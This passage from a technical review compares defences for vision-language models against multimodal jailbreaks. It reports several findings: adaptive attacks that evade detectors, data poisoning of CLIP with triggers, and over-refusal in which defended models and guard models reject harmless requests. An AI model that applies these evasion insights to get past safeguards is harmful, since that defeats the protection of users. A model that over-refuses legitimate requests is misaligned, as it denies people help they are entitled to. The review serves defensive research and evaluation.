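where the first loss falls as the protected model becomes more likely to give a harmful answer and the second falls as VLMShield becomes more likely to pass the input. Another attack buried one harmful passage among harmless ones. The protected model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All figures are in per cent.

| Attack | Passed the detector | Obtained a harmful answer | Product of the two |
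|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text, $\lambda=0.5$ | 4.83 | 42.74 | 2.06 |
| Image and text, $\lambda=1$ | 6.02 | 12.37 | 0.74 |
| One harmful passage in 100 | 8.73 | 43.80 | 3.82 |

The paper's introduction gives 1.41% as the highest success rate, but its results go as high as 3.82%. Multiplying the rates of passing the detector and obtaining a harmful answer also assumes that the two are independent. Counting the inputs that did both would have avoided this assumption.

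A bigger doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. With $\lambda=1$, the attacker optimises only for evasion, controls both image and text, and can compute gradients through the detector, yet 94% of attempts fail. The Robust CLIP tests showed that ordinary CLIP is easy to fool with noise. VLMShield's classifier may be harder to fool, but a stronger search might well get more attacks past it.

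### Do jailbreaks deviate from ordinary inputs?

SelfGuard's premise fits perturbation attacks best, since ordinary photographs contain no computed noise. But SelfGuard uses only CLIP's embeddings of the image and text, and CLIP's parameters are public, so an attacker could try to compute noise that influences the protected model while keeping the embedding close to that of an ordinary picture.

Typographic attacks stand out in collections made up mostly of photographs, but people also upload screenshots, homework and handwritten notes. Among these, a sticky note with a harmful question is unusual only because the question is harmful. A detector that relies only on how inputs usually look would either miss the note or flag many harmless ones, which is why SelfGuard's list of harmful concepts matters.

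SelfGuard's premise may not hold for compositional harm. The photograph of the neighbour's parcel matches the request for a note to the courier, and the request contains no role-play and no obviously harmful words. All three parts of SelfGuard's score should be about as low as they would be if the parcel's real owner made the same request. SelfGuard's AUROC did fall to 0.854 on SIUO, a collection of requests whose image and text are each harmless alone.

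The premise can also fail when harmless inputs deviate from ordinary image-text pairs. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that detectors trained on a single class of input tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. Their alternative uses both harmless and malicious examples to separate malicious intent from unfamiliarity. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives up the advantage of training without malicious examples.

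Jing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that optimise image and text together to evade SelfGuard remain untested. SelfGuard adds up the three parts of its score, so a low value for one can offset a high value for another, and such an attacker would not have to make every part of the input look ordinary.

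## MMJ-Bench and later tests: how the defences compare and how they fare against informed attackers

Developers have mostly tested these defences with requests, models and judges they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested four defences against the same set of attacks. Two of its four authors, Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang, also developed CIDER, one of the defences tested.

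### Six attacks, four defences and six models

MMJ-Bench uses 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES are typographic attacks, though HADES also adds computed noise. VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM are perturbation attacks. The benchmark includes VisualAdv, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, with noise limits of 16/255 and 64/255 and with no limit.

The targets are open models from 2023 and early 2024: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and two sizes of MiniGPT-4. GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench judged the undefended models' answers, but only the classifier judged the defended ones.

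The attackers knew little about their targets. Weng and colleagues computed the VisualAdv images on one model and used them against others. They computed the ImgJP images on three models from the MiniGPT family. AttackVLM uses only the target's answers. The perturbation results therefore mostly show how well a defence stops noise made for a different model.

### Results by class of attack

The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, as measured by the classifier. AdaShield, which puts a defensive instruction before the user's text, was tested against only the first three attacks, and CIDER was tested against only noise.

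| Attack | Undefended | VLGuard | AdaShield-A | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1 | 8.5 | 0.9 | – | 12.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 | – | 11.7 |
| HADES | 26.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | – | 15.5 |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 36.5 | 2.6 | – | 4.3 | 24.1 |
| VisualAdv, 64/255 | 36.6 | 3.6 | – | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 39.8 | 2.6 | – | 2.8 | 25.9 |
| ImgJP | 42.1 | 2.3 | – | 2.7 | 20.8 |
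| AttackVLM | 38.1 | 0.8 | – | – | 19.6 |

JailGuard's average for HADES is recalculated here from the six models' results, because the paper's own average of 16.3% does not match them.

VLGuard, the small set of training examples, did well against both classes of attack. No attack succeeded on either LLaVA model once it was trained on VLGuard. The training helped Qwen-VL less, with FigStep's success rate falling only from 42% to 33% and MM-SafetyBench's from 27% to 25%.

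Weng and colleagues rank CIDER first against three of the noise attacks by average drop in attack success. But CIDER's average covers six models and VLGuard's only four. On the four models tested with both, VLGuard let through a slightly smaller share of attacks than CIDER in all three tests (e.g. 2.3% against 2.8% for ImgJP) and a much smaller share in the 64/255 test (3.6% against 9.1%).

The researchers also seem to have tested the defences on different numbers of requests. CIDER's rates are all multiples of 1/160 and AdaShield's of 1/175, so they probably set aside some of the 200 requests to tune each defence. That is good practice, but it makes small differences between the columns unreliable.

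Oddly, CIDER caught noise at 64/255 less often than either weaker or stronger noise. VisualAdv uses a single noisy image for every request, so this result may reflect that image more than the strength of the noise.

JailGuard, which compares the model's answers across altered copies of an input, was the weakest of the four defences. Weng and colleagues suggest that it depends too heavily on the model's refusals. They also ran it with random rotation alone instead of its default mix of alterations.

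### Ordinary questions and delay

MM-Vet measured how much each defence harmed ordinary use. The scores here are out of 100.

| Model | Undefended | VLGuard | AdaShield-A | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31 | 31 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 31 | 33 | 37 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen-VL | 49 | 50 | 50 | 29 | 25 |
| InstructBLIP | 26 | – | 30 | 13 | 18 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 23 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 4 |
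| MiniGPT-4 13B | 20 | – | 25 | 16 | 5 |

CIDER reduced the models' total scores by about a third, in line with the loss of about 30% reported in its own paper. The finding is more credible because it comes partly from CIDER's developers. JailGuard barely affected the LLaVA models but made MiniGPT-4 almost useless.

Weng and colleagues describe AdaShield's effect on ordinary questions as minimal to positive. That is true of most of the models, but LLaVA-1.5 lost half its score.

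The study lists added response time among its criteria but gives no figures for it. In tests by CIDER's developers, CIDER added about one second per input, while JailGuard took roughly eight times as long as the undefended model. VLGuard changes only the model's parameters, so it should add no delay except where a refusal and an answer differ in length.

### The blank-image baseline

The 2024 version of the study included a test that the published version leaves out. The researchers paired the harmful requests with a blank image, with no noise or lettering. The table gives average success rates over the six undefended models, as judged by GPT-4.

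| Image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Blank | 44.5% |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 41.5% |
| VisualAdv, 64/255 | 39.5% |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 44.1% |
| ImgJP | 46.1% |
| AttackVLM | 42.3% |

Four of the five noisy images were less effective than a blank one. The fifth, ImgJP, was more effective by 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 200 requests per model. On average, then, these models answered harmful requests because someone had typed the request and attached a picture, not because of the noise.

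This changes how to interpret the results of defences aimed at noise. A perfect denoiser would turn a noisy image into an ordinary one, and the model would answer about as often as before. An encoder that ignores noise completely would have the same problem, as FARE did in the jailbreak test by Schlarmann and colleagues.

CIDER avoids this problem only when it flags an image, because it then refuses the whole request. With a blank image, it would let most of the same requests through.

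The baseline does not prove that noise is harmless, because most of the noise was generated using other models, and noise often weakens when transferred. In the white-box test by Schlarmann and colleagues, noise doubled or tripled the number of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5. An average over six models can also hide an effect on one of them. Still, any test of a noise defence needs to include the same requests with a clean image, and few of the studies do this.

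### When a low success rate is not a sign of safety

The two judges in MMJ-Bench, GPT-4 and a classifier, gave roughly similar success rates for perturbation attacks but not for typographic ones. FigStep's average success rate was 51.7% according to GPT-4 and 25.1% according to the classifier, and the corresponding figures for HADES were 54.1% and 26.4%. HADES was the most effective attack according to GPT-4, while ImgJP was the most effective according to the classifier.

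Weng and colleagues suspect that models often describe an image's harmful content without carrying out the request. GPT-4 would count such a description as harmful, while the classifier might not. The benchmark used only the classifier to evaluate the defended models, so its results don't show how many of these descriptions the defences prevented.

Some models also resisted FigStep because they misunderstood it. InstructBLIP only repeated the words in the image. MiniGPT-4 apologised for being unable to generate pictures, which it had not been asked to do. A better model might understand the task and comply.

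### How defended models treat harmless requests

The original papers on VLGuard and AdaShield report near-zero success rates for some attacks. These results made Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) suspicious, and in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* they ask why vision-language models seem so easy both to attack and to defend. They attribute this partly to over-refusal.

Guo and colleagues gave defended models two kinds of harmless input. One was a safe picture from the VLGuard collection with a request to describe it. The other was a question from MM-SafetyBench with the harmful content removed, sent with a blank picture or none. Models defended with VLGuard or with AdaShield-S, the version with a fixed instruction, often refused both kinds. Some of the questions make no sense without their picture, so Guo and colleagues rely on the increase in refusals over the undefended model, not on the absolute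 rate.

This seems to conflict with MMJ-Bench, where VLGuard left MM-Vet scores almost unchanged. The likely reason is that MM-Vet's questions look nothing like a safety test, whereas Guo and colleagues took their harmless inputs from the same collections as the attacks. A defended model may have learned to refuse whatever resembles those collections. If so, it would rarely refuse questions about holiday photographs, but would more often refuse a request such as describing a news picture for a blind relative.

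### How far the judges disagree

Guo and colleagues compared two common ways of judging answers, a search for stock refusal phrases and Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds an answer harmful. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. In most of their tests, kappa was negative or close to 0.

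Kappa can be low even when the judges agree on most answers, as can happen when a defence gets nearly everything refused. Suppose each of two judges marks 5 of 100 answers as harmful, but they pick different ones. They agree on the other 90, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, so kappa is about -0.05. The low kappa still matters, because an attack success rate counts the answers judged harmful, and in this example the judges don't agree on any of those.

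To show that a phrase search is weak evidence of refusal, the researchers told models to add "I'm sorry" after answering each question. FigStep's measured success rate fell almost to zero on all three models tested, although the instruction did not stop them from answering first. On MM-Vet, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. InternVL2, the best of the three at following instructions, lost only a little accuracy, so it was clearly still answering the questions that the search counted as refused.

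### A text-only detector

Guo and colleagues also built a detector called LLM-Pipeline. A text-only language model classifies the user's text as safe or unsafe. If it is classified as safe, the vision-language model answers. In some tests, the detector also receives a caption of the image from another model.

On VLSafe, whose typed requests are openly harmful, Llama 3.1 8B missed 0.7% of them. On FigStep it missed 26.2%, which fell to 7.6% when its instructions named the kind of harm to look for. The same change cut the larger Llama 3.1 70B's miss rate from 35.2% to 2.8%. A real service could not tailor its instructions this way, since it does not know in advance which kind of harm a request involves. Guo and colleagues class FigStep's text as harmful, so their detector apparently read the request itself and not the harmless prompt that usually comes with the image.

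The detector did worse when it had to combine image and text. Without a caption or a hint, Llama 3.1 8B missed 77.7% of MM-SafetyBench's written-word attacks. Adding a caption, which put the picture into words, reduced that to 38.3%. On VLGuard's harmful questions about safe pictures, however, a caption only reduced the miss rate from 79.6% to 71.7%.

Captions appeared to raise Qwen2.5's miss rate on those questions from 11.1% to 79.9%. But Guo and colleagues read its answers and found that it often declined the harmful requests in words missing from the phrase list. Their comparison therefore has the same judging weakness that they criticise elsewhere.

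In tests with LLaVA-1.5, the detector balanced safety and usefulness better than one version of VLGuard training. The researchers argue that if an off-the-shelf language model does this well, it is hard to show with these benchmarks that a more elaborate defence is worthwhile. They do not present the detector as a better defence.

The researchers saw very little risk in two requests that VLGuard labels as harmful and Llama 3.1 classified as safe. Some of the detector's apparent misses may therefore be labelling errors.

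### Newer attacks and commercial models

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested more defences in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, including on a commercial model. Their judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, from 1 to 5 for how closely it follows the request, and from 1 to 5 for detail. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are at least 3.

Under this strict test, ImgJP succeeded 15.4% of the time against MiniGPT-4 13B, compared with 60% and 65.5% according to the two judges in MMJ-Bench. The tests also used different requests, but vague answers account for much of the low rate.

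The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4o in per cent. CS-DJ distracts the model with an unusual arrangement of visual material, MML disguises the request so the model must reconstruct it, and HIMRD splits a harmful request between image and text. QGuard is a separate model that vets requests, and MLLM-Protector checks the finished answer.

| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
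| None | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 |
| CIDER | 3.20 | 9.20 | 55.47 | 10.13 |
| JailGuard | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 |
| ECSO | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 |
| QGuard | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 | 3.73 |

CIDER and JailGuard have almost the same results, although CIDER compares embeddings and JailGuard compares answers. Both stopped most CS-DJ attacks and had almost no effect on FigStep and MML. CIDER's failures are expected, because none of the four attacks relies on computed noise. Its success against CS-DJ is harder to explain, but an unusual arrangement of images may change a lot when a denoiser smooths it. If so, a harmless collage might also trigger the alarm. The comparison reports only attack success rates, not refusals of harmless requests, so it cannot show whether this happens.

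The defences that judge what a request or an answer means did better on HIMRD, the attack closest to compositional harm. But checking the answer alone is not enough. MML still succeeded 56.27% of the time against ShieldLM, another model that checks answers, although the paper's text describes attack success rates with ShieldLM as consistently low.

Jia and colleagues also ran these attacks on undefended LLaVA-1.5. CS-DJ never succeeded and MML succeeded 0.67% of the time, far less than on GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 probably cannot follow such complicated prompts, just as InstructBLIP could not follow FigStep, so these low rates are hardly evidence that it is safer. Testing a defence only on LLaVA-1.5 would show almost nothing about how well the defence stops these attacks.

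Commercial models from 2025 varied widely, with no research defence added:

| Model | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.20 | 9.73 | 15.27 | 5.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.20 | 14.27 | 7.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.80 | 32.00 | 50.67 | 30.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 13.87 | 23.40 | 52.20 | 17.40 |

In MMJ-Bench, FigStep succeeded on 84% of requests to LLaVA-1.5, as judged by GPT-4, but it had become a weak attack on the best of these services. Jia and colleagues suggest that many open models lack filters that read text in images. The success rates alone are not enough to tell whether a developer used such a filter, adversarial training, a consistency check or better safety training in general. The developers have since released newer models, so the figures describe the services as they were in 2025.

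### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

All these comparisons use attacks that existed before the defence met them. Let $\text{ASR}(D,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$. A benchmark measures this for a few attacks in a fixed set $A_0$, but an attacker can choose from a much larger set $A$, so

$$\max_{a\in A_0}\text{ASR}(D,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}\text{ASR}(D,a).$$

The gap can be large, because the attacks in $A_0$ were designed to beat models without the defence. The defence's developers have usually seen those attacks, and may have used some of them to set a threshold or trained on similar examples.

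Attackers can also try again. If a defence lets through 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a higher chance.

Results for VLGuard show how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. In MMJ-Bench, ImgJP never succeeded against the LLaVA models trained on VLGuard. When Yin and colleagues computed the noise against the trained models, it succeeded 62% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

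A white-box test is not necessarily fully adaptive. Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, train a model to disrupt its own internal states when they start to lead to harmful output. The method's developers reported that it cut a vision-language model's compliance with harmful requests by 84% under a white-box image attack. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler later found that earlier tests had overestimated the method's robustness to attacks on a language model's embeddings. Images also reach the language model as embeddings, so the 84% figure may also be an overestimate.

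In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 language-model defences they examined. Their tests used text, not images.

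## SIUO: when image and text agree and each is harmless

An ordinary photograph and an ordinary question can together produce a harmful answer, without an attacker having to defeat any defence. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark made up entirely of such pairs. One of its cases concerns flying kites near power lines. Neither a photograph of power lines nor a question about kites is harmful alone, but a model that is given both and explains how to launch the kite could get someone killed.

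### Building the benchmark

The researchers counted an image as safe if it came from social media or a user's camera, had no added noise or distortion, and showed no violence or other explicitly harmful content. They counted a text as safe if it contained no such content and did not openly encourage illegal or dangerous behaviour. "Safe" therefore means "not obviously harmful", which is about as much as a filter could establish by checking the image and text separately.

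People wrote 167 of the 269 cases. They either thought of a risky situation and searched for a picture of it, or started from an everyday picture and wrote text that made it risky. GPT-4o helped produce the other 102. For each harmless image, it described what might go wrong and wrote a question. It then removed anything from the question that the image already showed, so that the text alone wouldn't reveal the danger, and added whatever a reader would need to infer it. A smaller model answered each question without its image, and GPT-4o discarded the question if the exchange looked unsafe. Of 1,019 questions, 964 passed this test, but human reviewers kept only 102.

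Commercial safety filters agreed that the inputs look harmless. The filter for GPT-4V rated about 95% of them safe, and Gemini's about 96%.

SIUO's two main scores are the safe rate, which is the share of answers that are safe, and the effective rate, which is the share that are useful. A bare refusal can be safe without being effective. This matters because the user is the person in danger in many SIUO cases, so the best answer to the kite question, for example, is a warning.

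### How models did in 2024

The researchers tested 15 models on the 167 human-written cases, and people judged the answers. GPT-4V had the highest safe rate, 53.3%, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%. Most models did especially badly on privacy and religion.

The models usually gave helpful answers. GPT-4V judged 95.8% of GPT-4o's answers effective, but only 46.7% both safe and effective. The cases that GPT-4o had helped write were easier, as Gemini 1.5's safe rate was 74.5% on those and 52.1% on the human-written ones. A larger benchmark written with GPT-4o's help might therefore make models look safer than they are.

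*MSTS* (2025) found similar problems with 400 prompts whose full meaning appears only when image and text are combined. Models were safer when given the same prompts as text alone. Some open models were "safe by accident" because they failed to understand even simple prompts, much as InstructBLIP resisted FigStep by misreading it.

### Results on newer models

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran the human-written SIUO cases on newer open models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. ETA is a defence that checks the image and the model's answer for signs of harm and steers the answer if it finds any. SRT is the researchers' own method.

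| Model | Undefended | ETA | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 55.7 | 23.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 | 61.1 | 41.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 31.1 |

Without defences, the best of these models gave unsafe answers as often as GPT-4V had in 2024, although different judges scored the two. Larger models were not reliably safer. Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe answers 54.5% of the time, more than its 8B version. The study included no commercial models, so it doesn't show how the leading services would do.

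ETA hardly changed the results on three of the four models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the improvement was three answers out of 167. Yet ETA cut FigStep's success rate by 45% to 79% on the same models, so it can evidently detect harmful words in a picture. Zou and colleagues found that pictures shift a model's activations, and developed ShiftDC to correct this. It did little better than ETA on SIUO and made InternVL2-8B less safe.

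To see why models fail, Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, half of them to SIUO questions. In 37%, the model had apparently missed the risky part of the image, so better image recognition alone would fix only a minority of these failures. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky part but raised no concern. For example, when a user asked for a slogan for a livestream in which they planned to eat a huge number of burgers within 24 hours, the model recognised the burgers and wrote an enthusiastic slogan.

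### SRT: borrowing the model's reaction to harmful text

The same models refuse reliably when the harm is in the text. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text carried the harmful cue, but only 53.3% of the time when the image did. Safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT) tries to make models react to harmful cues in images as they do to those in text.

1. The researchers averaged the model's activations over harmful typed requests that it refused, and over risky image-text requests that it wrongly answered. The difference between the averages gives a direction for each layer $\ell$:

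$$v_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{text}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{image-text}} .$$

2. They added each direction to the model's activations and measured how much the tendency to refuse rose on risky requests, $\Delta_{\text{risky}}$, and on ordinary questions, $\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}$. They kept the direction with the largest value of $\Delta_{\text{risky}}-\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}$.

3. Training then adjusted this direction and left the model itself unchanged. One part of the loss preserved the direction's effect on risky requests. The other penalised any change it caused to activations and answers on ordinary questions.

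4. In use, the program adds the finished direction to the activations for every input.

SRT adds the same direction to every input, so the direction can't distinguish harmful pairs from harmless ones. The model's later layers have to do that, and SRT only makes them more sensitive to harm. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that SRT therefore needs a model that already refuses harmful text.

Training took about half an hour on four GPUs. The risky examples were 300 image-text pairs from VLSBench, which combines harmless text with harmful images. SIUO's images are harmless, so the improvement on SIUO shows that the method also works on a different kind of pair.

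Refusals explain only part of the gain. The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 33.7% to 61.0% on Gemma-3-12B. Scores on two general tests, MME and L-Bench, fell by about 1% or less on both models. The slight rise in Qwen3-VL-8B's MM-Vet score is weak evidence about its general ability, because the researchers used all the MM-Vet questions as their ordinary examples in training.

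None of these tests includes harmless requests that look risky, and one printed example suggests that this omission could be a problem. In it, a user asks about swapping parts of a "mechanical item" that the photograph shows to be a pistol. The original model gave general advice, such as treating the gun as loaded and following the manual. With SRT, the model refused to discuss the matter, even for maintenance. An owner with a legitimate question might reasonably call that over-refusal.

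### Why agreement does not separate harmful from harmless

Surface-level consistency is a separate matter from harm, and all four combinations occur.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Image and text agree** | A photograph of the user's own parcel, with "write a note to the courier saying this parcel is mine" | A photograph of a neighbour's parcel, with the same words |
| **Image and text do not agree** | A holiday photograph attached to a question about tax | A holiday photograph attached to a request for a cruel poem about a colleague |

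Suppose the check gives both parcel requests a similarity of 0.30 and both holiday requests 0.10. If it flags scores below 0.20, it catches the poem but also flags the tax question, and it misses the neighbour's parcel. If it flags scores above 0.20, it catches the neighbour's parcel but also flags the owner's request, and it misses the poem. Either way, it flags half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

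More complicated rules don't help. Let $s$ be the agreement score and $F$ the set of scores that the check flags, which could be a single range or several. The check is useful only to the extent that

$$\Pr(s\in F\mid \text{harmful})-\Pr(s\in F\mid \text{harmless})$$

is greater than zero. If harmful and harmless requests have the same distribution of scores, this difference is zero for every possible $F$.

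Real requests do not divide evenly among the four cells. A threshold would catch some attacks if most attacks on a service used unrelated pictures and most honest users sent related ones. But attackers can choose which cell their requests fall in, and compositional harm usually falls in the top right cell even when the attacker makes no effort to evade the check.

SelfGuard's AUROC of 0.854 on SIUO does not necessarily contradict this, because its score combines agreement with a comparison to a list of harmful concepts. The AUROC is also hard to interpret because SIUO contains only harmful pairs. The harmless ones must come from another collection, so a detector can score well by telling the collections apart.

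In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five datasets, not including SIUO, and found that image data alone could predict the safety labels in each. On VLGuard, a simple classifier given only coarse colour statistics reached an AUROC of 0.99.

Their own test removes these shortcuts by pairing each of two kinds of scene with each of two kinds of request. For example, the food in an image may be fresh or spoiled, and the request may be to describe the dish or to explain how to serve it. Only asking how to serve the spoiled dish is harmful. A rule that uses only the image gives the spoiled dish the same score for both requests, so it can rank the harmful combination first at most half the time. A rule that uses only the text has the same limit.

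Linear classifiers trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activations ranked the harmful combination first in 95.8% of groups, so the activations contain the necessary information about both scene and request. However, classifiers that received separately processed images and texts reached 93.0%, possibly by adding a score for a hazardous scene to a score for a request to act. Addition wouldn't work for the parcel, because a neighbour's name on a label isn't hazardous in itself. When Zhang and colleagues tested trained classifiers on a different benchmark, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, too low for a practical filter.

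### What this means for each defence

**Denoising.** SIUO's photographs contain no computed noise, so CIDER has nothing to detect.

JailGuard compares a model's answers and relies on the model's own refusals, but in most of the failures Xiao and colleagues read, the model responded to the risky object without raising any concern. JailGuard would therefore probably get eight similar answers and pass the input, though this is a prediction, not a test result.

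FARE's adversarial training against noise doesn't help when the image contains no adversarial noise. The inner search in SafeMLLM and E²AT never produces a harmless question that becomes harmful when paired with a harmless picture, so the model gets no examples of when to refuse such a question. SafeMLLM did generalise to typographic attacks, but the images in those attacks still display harmful words.

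A developer could instead define the permitted change as replacing the picture, and train on whichever replacement makes the model fail.

A check that judges the harm of the whole request, like DefenSee's audit, can catch compositional harm if the input contains the fact that determines whether the request is harmful. If nothing shows whether the user is the person named on the parcel, for example, even a perfect check would have to rely on a guess or on more information from the user.

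Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, trained a guard model, a separate model that vets requests, to make this kind of judgement. Their guard, PerceptGuard, accepts text, images, audio and video. It estimates a risk $r_i$ for each part of a request and a risk $r_J$ for the whole, both between 0 and 1. When every part is harmless but the whole is harmful, training adds the penalty

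$$\max\big\{0,\; 0.2+\max_i r_i-r_J\big\}.$$

If the riskiest part scores 0.1 and the whole request scores 0.15, the penalty is 0.15. It falls to zero once the whole request scores at least 0.3. A similar penalty stops the guard from scoring a harmless request much higher than its harmless parts, and another stops harmless material from lowering the score of a request that has a harmful part.

Adding these penalties to ordinary training on safety labels raised the share of attacks detected from 71.4% to 76.2% on the researchers' own benchmark. Training the model further to explain its verdicts and recognise disguised intent raised it to 86.1%. Only 1,450 of the benchmark's 11,024 attacks consist entirely of harmless parts, so these rates mostly reflect attacks with at least one harmful part.

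### CASCADE: a consistency check that held up

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CASCADE, which looks for poisoned training data by comparing images with captions. It kept working when attackers deliberately made the two match. This seems to count against the argument, but CASCADE does not look for jailbreaks.

In the attacks it targets, someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the photographs used to train CLIP and replaces their captions with ones about, say, bananas. CLIP learns to associate the trigger with bananas and then classifies any picture containing the trigger as a banana.

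CASCADE inspects the training data in two stages. The first uses part of a captioning model to turn the image embedding $u$ into a text embedding $\hat v$ that reflects what the picture shows. It compares this with the embedding $v$ of the actual caption:

$$\Delta=\big|\cos(u,\hat v)-\cos(u,v)\big| .$$

A large $\Delta$ suggests that the caption does not describe the picture. The second stage treats the 100 most suspicious pairs as probable poison and compares their captions with those of uncertain pairs. Poisoned captions resemble one another because they all concern the attacker's chosen subject.

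Chen and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks. To weaken the first stage, they optimised the trigger so that the altered images' embeddings moved towards those of captions about the target. In two versions, they also varied the captions to weaken the second stage. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Attack | AUROC | Clean pairs flagged when all poison is caught | Attack success after filtering |
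|---|---|---|---|
| Nine existing attacks, average | 0.987 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Trigger matched to captions | 0.958 | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| The same, with paraphrased captions | 0.948 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| The same, with newly written captions | 0.939 | 11.4% | 11.0% |

Without CASCADE, the adaptive attacks succeeded between 79% and 90% of the time, so the defence clearly still helps. But although AUROC fell only slightly, attack success with the defence in place rose from almost nothing to around one in ten.

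The results for the first stage alone fit the argument about agreement well. That stage reduced attack success to zero for seven of the nine existing attacks, but BadCLIP still succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 98.9% with no defence. BadCLIP optimises its trigger in the embedding space that images and captions share, so its poisoned pairs probably match better than most. Adding the second stage cut its success to 0.3%. CASCADE worked there because the captions resembled one another, regardless of whether each caption fitted its image.

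The adaptive attacks may also not have been the strongest possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first stage withstood them because the captioning model represents images differently from the encoder under attack. The attackers did not optimise the trigger against the captioning model, and an attacker who did might have more success.

Poisoning also differs from jailbreaking in a way that helps the defender. A poisoner must attach a false caption to a picture to teach the model a false association, so the attack always contains some mismatch, which the poisoner can disguise but not remove. The photograph of the neighbour's parcel matches the request, so there is no mismatch to detect.

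A defender against poisoning can also search the whole dataset for groups of similar captions, whereas a jailbreak may arrive as a single request. False alarms also do less harm when filtering training data. Throwing away clean training pairs lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than one percentage point in the adaptive tests, but a service that wrongly blocked one request in ten would lose its users. Chen and colleagues note that CASCADE does not readily extend to detection while a model is in use.

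### Harmless pairs that look unsafe

The opposite error is to treat a harmless request as unsafe because part of it looks harmful. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMSafeAware to measure both errors. It has 1,000 image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination and 500 "over-safety" pairs, in which the image or the text seems unsafe alone but the combination is harmless. For example, printing the first chapter of the book in a picture may infringe copyright if the book is a recent novel, but not if it is in the public domain.

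The researchers asked nine models from 2023 and 2024 whether each text was safe given its image. Claude 3 classified nearly all the harmful pairs correctly but only 1.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V did best on the harmless pairs, with 41.1%, while people got 95.2% right. Two-thirds of the benchmark is harmful, so always answering "unsafe" would score 66.7% overall, and no model beat that score.

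Newer guard models still make this error often. Jiang and colleagues tested six on 428 of the over-safety pairs.

| Guard model | Harmless pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | 78.3% |
| SingGuard-4B | 68.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni (a general model used as a guard) | 65.0% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 56.1% |
| PerceptGuard | 42.5% |

These rates are not typical of ordinary use. Of 550 harmless combinations without such misleading parts, PerceptGuard flagged 8.5%, Qwen3-Omni 10.2% and GuardReasoner-Omni 24.0%. The guards appear to react to the alarming part and give too little weight to what makes the combination harmless.

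PerceptGuard's training may even encourage this. One of its penalties keeps the risk of a harmful whole close to that of its harmful part. No penalty covers the opposite case, where a harmless context makes an alarming part acceptable. The guard has to learn that from whatever examples its ordinary safety labels include.

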